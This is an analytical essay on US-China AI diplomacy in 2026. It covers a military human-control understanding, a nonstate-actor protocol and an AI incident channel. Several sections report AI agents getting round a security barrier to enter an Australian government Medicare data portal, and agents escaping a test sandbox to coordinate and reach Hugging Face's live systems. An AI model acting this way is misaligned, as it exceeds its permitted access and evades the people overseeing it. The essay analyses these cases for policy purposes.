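The best defence of the summit in the Reuters analysis came from Even Rogers Pay, a director at the Beijing consultancy Trivium China. Pay said the meeting was "actually a significant step" after the midterms and the Nvidia scandal, though it might seem to have made little progress compared with earlier ones. Pay argued that a year of trade talks had already harvested the "low-hanging fruits".

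Pay and the critics are using different baselines. Pay was comparing the Shenzhen meeting with what might have happened in November without it. The meeting looks disappointing compared with those in May and September, which produced the Board of Trade, an AI dialogue and an extension of the truce. But most of these were arrangements for further work, and the presidents met in Shenzhen only eight weeks after the Washington summit.

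The summit could have gone quite badly. Trump's party had just lost control of Congress, and lawmakers in both parties were pressing for a harder line on China. In the week of the summit, a House committee report called for restrictions on investment in China's aerospace sector, and a senator introduced a bill to end China's normal trade status. The administration was considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese AI models. Given this pressure, it matters that both presidents attended and left on good terms.

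Pay's argument sets the bar too low, because if avoiding a breakdown is enough, only a public quarrel counts as failure. It is also hard to know whether the meeting caused the stability, since Trump and Xi both had reasons to keep the truce going until Miami. The truce's expiry on 10 January will be a fairer test.

Kuo would probably accept Pay's description of a holding pattern but, unlike Pay, thinks the delay helps Xi. The record on farm goods and rare earths supports Kuo's view, because the United States is still waiting for much of what it wants. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official who now works for a think tank in Beijing, said the Chinese had "learned their lesson" and would carry out their side of a promise "step by step".

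Shen was talking about the relationship in general. If Chinese officials treat AI the same way, they might be withholding confirmation of the military rule until they get something for it. That explanation for Beijing's silence is not very convincing, because Beijing confirmed the AI dialogue in May without getting anything obvious in return.

Stable relations help the understanding somewhat, because China has broken off military talks when relations were bad. Shen does not expect much from Miami beyond stability, "and that's enough". It may be enough for trade, where each month of the truce spares companies on both sides higher tariffs. But stability does much less for a rule on military AI if the officers who are supposed to follow it still haven't been told what it is.

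## AI risks that a rule on military decisions leaves open

Even if officers learned the rule and obeyed it, it would bind only the US and Chinese armed forces, and many of the dangers that worry AI experts come from elsewhere. A terrorist could get a model's help in making a pathogen, a company could lose track of a system it had built, or developers could cut short their safety tests because a rival was close behind.

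Most of the expert comment on these wider dangers dates from around the two leaders' summits in May and September, before Bessent announced the understanding in November. The arguments still apply to a rule on military decisions, but the experts were not judging the understanding itself.

### Weapons, misuse, loss of control and the race

Bessent was addressing one risk, that armed forces will give AI authority over weapons, and the rule has gaps even there. On 17 September, AsiaOne's *US, China security experpts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reported a warning from American and Chinese experts whose joint dialogue helps inform official talks. They said that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation, the government on the receiving end might have minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked it.

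Bessent's rule would help somewhat there. It would bar both armies from letting software start such an operation, if it counted as "major", and would require a person to decide on any retaliation. But that person would have the same few minutes to decide, and perhaps no way to tell whether a foreign general, a criminal or a malfunctioning program was responsible. If the program belonged to a civilian company, no army would have broken the rule.

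The understanding does not address misuse of AI by criminals and terrorists, who don't act on either government's orders. In July, Brookings listed a few dangers that the two governments could discuss as technical matters, including two that the understanding leaves out: models that help people attack computer networks, and models that make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons easier to build.

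Hackers who work for governments fall between these two risks. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, published in May, describes a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Hackers affiliated with China had used AI to attack 30 organisations, and the AI did most of the work by itself. By Anthropic's account, people still chose the targets and approved a few important steps. Because humans were "involved" and the campaign was espionage rather than military action in the ordinary sense, it could happen again without breaching any of Bessent's three versions of the rule.

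Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, whoever built it and for whatever purpose. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing*, written shortly before the May summit, describes a trip to China devoted to this risk and expresses the fear that advanced systems would become too autonomous and too capable for people to "reliably oversee and correct". A rule on military decisions offers little protection against this risk because it assumes that AI systems will follow instructions. Requiring an officer's approval before an attack is useful only if the system does not attack without it.

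The Chinese readout covers more kinds of AI than Bessent's account. It says Xi wanted AI always to remain under human control, which, if he meant it literally, includes companies' software as well as armies' drones. Bessent's account has more detail on weapons, but neither describes a way to keep the promise.

ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), published on 29 September, found that analysts disagreed about how likely a serious loss of control is but agreed that an extinction-level disaster would not spare either country. The article also cited a senior safety researcher at Anthropic who had put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at 10%. Nobody can derive such a number from past cases, but it does show that people who build these systems take the danger seriously and that military decisions are not their main concern.

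The last risk is that competition will weaken safety work. In a May policy memo summarised by the news site Domino Theory, Anthropic said that if Chinese models caught up with American ones, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release products sooner and spend less time on safety. Governments might also hesitate to regulate "for fear of falling behind".

A hypothetical laboratory with a six-month lead could test a new model for five months and still release it first. With a one-month lead, the same tests would put it four months behind. Anthropic concluded that the United States should protect its lead with tighter export controls, which would also suit Anthropic commercially. But an American laboratory's nearest rival is usually another American laboratory, so a long lead over China would not by itself give anyone time for longer tests.

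Companies can sometimes resist the pressure. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI also scaled back development, according to ABC News. Amodei warned at the time that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reported that, as Xi's visit ended on 26 September, Trump told reporters the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He also didn't want to "integrate" American AI work with China's, saying "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Two months later Bessent presented the military understanding as having nothing to do with competition. He meant this as reassurance that the rule would last, but it also means the rule was never intended to slow the AI race.

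### An AI agent in an Australian health database

In June 2026 an AI agent from OpenAI was gathering Australian health data when a security barrier blocked it. CCTV reported in its October programme that the agent worked out another way in. It entered a data portal run by a government agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, where it obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. The portal held data on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

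OpenAI discovered the breach during a review in August, emailed the Australian government on 10 September and apologised publicly on 28 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026).

CCTV, China's state broadcaster, called the breach the first time anywhere that AI had broken into a government system on its own initiative. That is hard to establish, since OpenAI itself took about two months to notice the breach. CCTV also had an obvious interest in an American company's embarrassment. But OpenAI apologised, so the basic facts are not in dispute.

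No soldier, criminal or terrorist took part in the breach, and nobody made a military decision, so the understanding doesn't apply even on the broadest reading of Bessent's words. The breach still raises the question of whether a similar rule for civilian AI would have prevented it.

A rule that a person must start the operation would not have prevented the breach, because somebody presumably gave the agent its task. A rule that a person must be able to stop it would also have failed. OpenAI could probably have switched the agent off at any moment, but nobody there knew there was anything to stop. The breach was therefore a failure of oversight rather than a complete loss of control. Requiring a person to approve each step could have worked if that person had understood what the agent was about to do, but companies build agents so that nobody has to approve each step.

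The case would have been far more dangerous if the agent had entered a Chinese government server during a crisis over Taiwan. Investigators in Beijing could have traced the intrusion to a leading American company's computers and asked Washington for an explanation. American officials would have denied everything, because neither they nor the company knew about the intrusion. If the company had found the cause two months later, the true explanation, that a program did it without anyone's order, would have sounded like a cover story.

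CCTV's programme also described an internal safety test in July in which OpenAI agents broke out of their sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely. They set up a network to coordinate with one another and got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Again, no army was involved, although armies would like AI to break into networks and coordinate attacks.

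### The protocol announced in May

Washington and Beijing already had two arrangements that might apply to civilian AI. The first dates from Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Nonstate actors are groups, such as terrorists and criminal gangs, that do not act for a government.

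Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed the AI dialogue on 19 May. Domino Theory quoted him as saying its purpose was that AI "will better contribute to the progress of human civilization". He didn't repeat the purpose Bessent had given. Beijing's prompt confirmation in May is therefore a weaker precedent than it first appears. Chinese officials may be content to endorse the general part of an American claim without addressing the specific part, which would also fit what they have said since Shenzhen.

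Kennedy, a speaker at a CSIS (2026) event in May, thought the summit had produced "mostly old wine, new bottles" and that the AI protocol was basically an extension of a Biden-era agreement with a different structure. The history supports him, since according to CCTV the two governments agreed on an AI dialogue after the 2023 San Francisco summit and held the first session in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Cipher Brief, an American national security site, was therefore mistaken when it called the 2026 plan the "first ever" intergovernmental dialogue on AI. It was also much more hopeful than Kennedy, suggesting that Trump and Xi might reach an AI arrangement this year of "incalculable value" to humanity.

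On 15 May, the Atlantic Council's *What did Trump and Xi accomplish?* (2026) described the May summit as a big show "with little to show for it", and listed technology among the subjects without a major agreement. At CSIS, Lauryn Williams and Kuhu Badgi found little sign of progress on the main disputes over AI. They thought the deeper difficulty was that each government wanted the best commercial models in order to win but feared the harm those models could do. Neither had a comprehensive framework for handling that tension at home, let alone with a rival.

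Open models also make the protocol's stated aim harder to achieve. Brookings noted in July that almost all Chinese models are open source, so anyone, including a terrorist, can download and modify them without the developer's knowledge. American policy also encourages open models, though the leading American companies keep their best ones closed. Brookings advised Washington not to use the talks to press China to restrict its models, because Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold back its industry. The two governments could still cooperate on safeguards that remain effective after a model is modified, which Brookings called an unsolved technical problem.

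With closed models, the problem is mistrust between the two governments. In April Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown flaws in software. It withheld the model from the public but gave selected organisations access so they could strengthen their defences. By July 150 organisations in 15 countries were in the programme, none of them Chinese, and Amodei had turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access. An American official negotiating the protocol would have to ask China to help keep such models from criminals while the United States was denying China access to them.

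Brookings hoped only that specialists would meet regularly, compare their methods for testing models and share ways to keep models inside safe environments. The last suggestion appeared in July, the same month OpenAI's agents escaped from such an environment. Regular technical meetings wouldn't have prevented the escape, but they could help Chinese laboratories learn from it before something similar happened there.

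### The incident channel agreed in September

The second arrangement is closer to what the Medicare case seems to call for. *China and the US are competing for AI dominance* (Chan, 2026) reports that Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September and afterwards proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. After Xi's visit a few days later, both governments announced a channel for AI-related incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would also meet by November.

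Accounts differ on whether the channel is running yet. Mills mentioned only an agreement to discuss one, but Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who now heads the Asia Society, told CCTV that he understood it was already running. Chris Lehane, who leads OpenAI's global policy work, said on the same programme that people had talked about something like the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow.

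The Cold War hotline carried encrypted text, not speech. It could work because a president always knew whether he had ordered an attack. In an AI incident, the government sending the message may know less than the one receiving it. OpenAI would have had to notice a breach like the Australian one and tell the American government before the AI channel could have carried any warning about it. Australia isn't a party to that channel. Officials also might not think that a health statistics portal matters to national security, which is the threshold in Bessent's proposal.

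So the channel needs to be backed by a duty on companies to look for such incidents and report them quickly. ABC News reported that OpenAI called in September for secure channels through which governments and critical infrastructure operators could share information about threats and vulnerabilities. That is encouraging, but a company can support such sharing in general and still be slow to report its own mistakes.

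Analysts were cautious in September but more positive than in May. CBS News reported on 26 September that the summit had produced no major breakthrough. But analysts valued the new working groups because the groups could stop disputes from escalating. Analysts quoted by ABC News on 29 September thought substantial cooperation was unlikely soon, but expected modest steps that might lead to deeper ties.

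The table sets the two arrangements beside the understanding as Bessent described it.

| Risk | Shenzhen understanding | May protocol | September channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with authority over weapons | Covered, on unsettled terms | Not covered | Could carry an explanation after an accident |
| Misuse by criminals or terrorists | Not covered | Its purpose, according to Bessent | Could carry a warning |
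| Loss of control | Covered only inside the armed forces, and only while systems obey | Could help if experts share safety methods | Could carry a warning once somebody notices |
| A race that weakens safety work | Left out deliberately | Not covered | Not covered |

The race is the only risk that none of the three addresses, and it makes the other risks worse because a company in a hurry has less time to find out whether its model will help a terrorist or escape from a test.

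### Whether a narrow promise leads to wider ones

People who welcome small agreements usually argue that they build trust. Brookings thought in July that the two governments might eventually discuss red lines, once gradual confidence-building had restored a minimum of trust. Junmin Wang, a sociologist at the University of Memphis, took a similar view of the May summit in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. Wang found the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology, but counted the effort to build institutions for dealing with shared vulnerabilities among its profound but less noticeable achievements.

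Experts on both sides also seem to agree on more than their governments do. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, a contributor describes talks on loss of control and on AI's role in cyber and biological threats. Many participants shared worries across political lines and increasingly accepted that some risks are too large for any country to handle alone. But people who attend such talks are likely to favour cooperation already, and they have no command authority.

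A military rule could plausibly be one of these early steps. Before the May summit, the South China Morning Post reported that the two sides might discuss their 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons in more detail. If Trump and Xi extended that principle to other weapons in November, they were doing something that people had already proposed.

The record since 2024 is less encouraging for the trust-building argument. Biden and Xi made their nuclear promise in Lima in November 2024, and CCTV's history of the talks lists nothing further until May 2026, 18 months later. According to Brookings, the turning point came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced what Mythos could do. On this account, alarm about a new model did more to revive the talks than goodwill left over from Lima. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the promise, because Trump replaced Biden two months after it and a trade war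 followed. Still, if it took that alarm to restart the talks, the narrow promise wasn't building much trust by itself.

Someone who thinks loss of control is the largest danger could call the military rule a distraction. Presidents have little time for AI, and if Trump and Xi used theirs in Shenzhen to discuss who approves an air strike, they had none left to discuss agents that break out of laboratories. Politicians may also feel they have dealt with AI safety once they can announce that humans will stay in charge of military AI.

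This objection seems only partly right. An unwritten understanding probably took the two governments little effort, so it can't have displaced much. The subjects also overlap, because an army that insists on being able to stop its systems has a reason to fund research into stopping them, and civilian developers could use the results. Complacency is a more serious worry, since some headlines made the understanding sound stronger than anything Bessent described.

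A third group doubts that either kind of promise can hold while the two countries are rivals. On 16 September, analysts told CBS News, for *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (2026), that the race risked driving humanity "off a cliff". The next day, ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) observed that each country sees the other as the problem. Later that month, Sarah Kreps, director of the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but had also declared AI valuable in global competition. "That makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together," she said.

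Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment complained to Chan on 20 September that talks on AI were "getting caught in the ups and downs" of the wider relationship. The talks depend on when summits are held, and a quarrel over Taiwan or trade could stop them again.

In October, CCTV broadcast a more hopeful comparison from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won the Nobel Prize in Physics for work behind modern AI. Hinton pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to prevent nuclear war at the height of their hostility because neither wanted one, and that no country wants AI to take over either.

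Hinton and Kreps can both be right, because rivalry obstructs some kinds of cooperation more than others. Neither government gains when a terrorist makes a pathogen or a company's AI agent strays into a foreign database, so each has reason to act whatever it thinks of the other. Brookings called such steps "parallel", a term it took from Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, meaning that neither side has to bargain for them.

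Parallel steps do much less to slow the race. A government that slows its laboratories falls behind if the other doesn't. Slowing down together would require the kind of bargain that Brookings wanted to keep out of the talks, and a way to check compliance. Analysts disagree about what the United States should offer or withhold. Domino Theory reported in May that Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls under Biden, wants tighter controls alongside safety talks, while the journalist Sebastian Mallaby would consider loosening them in exchange for a safety pact.

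### Human control outside the armed forces

In November two appeals for human control went well beyond military AI. One was an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, titled (in translation) *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build ever better ones, could threaten human survival.

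Sheehan called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest yet in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The party's own theory journal would be unlikely to publish an argument that its leaders considered absurd, though an essay is not a government decision and China has a strategic interest in warnings that might slow the leading American companies.

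The essay also makes Xi's sentence in Shenzhen look a little less like a stock phrase. If party theorists fear that models will escape human constraints, Xi may have meant human control of AI in general, with armed forces as only one example. Bessent would then have reported the part of Xi's position that Washington could most easily accept. Trump has been much less worried about the broader danger. On the day he received Xi in September, he wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", and The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this as a sign that he still opposed guardrails.

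The other appeal came on 30 November, ten days after Bessent's interview, when the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that a tipping point might be near, after which AI would improve itself without human direction. His office published the announcement as *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026).

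Burnham's proposal has more parts than Bessent's. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and plans to use it to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham has indicated that these international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). That may bring other countries in sooner, but Britain will be asking them to accept principles it hasn't yet written into a dedicated law of its own.

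Disclosure and independent checks are the parts most relevant to the Medicare breach. An outside inspector might have asked how OpenAI monitored its agents, and a deadline for disclosure could have given the company a reason to look sooner. Independent checks could also reveal whether a model gives dangerous help to criminals. The race would be harder to address because nothing in the four headings requires a government or company to slow down. But requiring the same checks everywhere would at least stop laboratories from gaining time by skipping them.

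The United States and China both belong to the G20, and either could refuse Burnham's proposed compact. Eleven days before Burnham's announcement, Trump vowed in Shenzhen to block "globalist regulation" of AI, and a compact with independent checks seems to fit that description. If Bessent's account is right, Burnham could reply that Trump has already accepted human control in the most sensitive field. The government of Australia, also a G20 member, learned of the June breach from an email in September, so its negotiators will probably care more about a deadline for disclosure than about another statement that humans should be in control.
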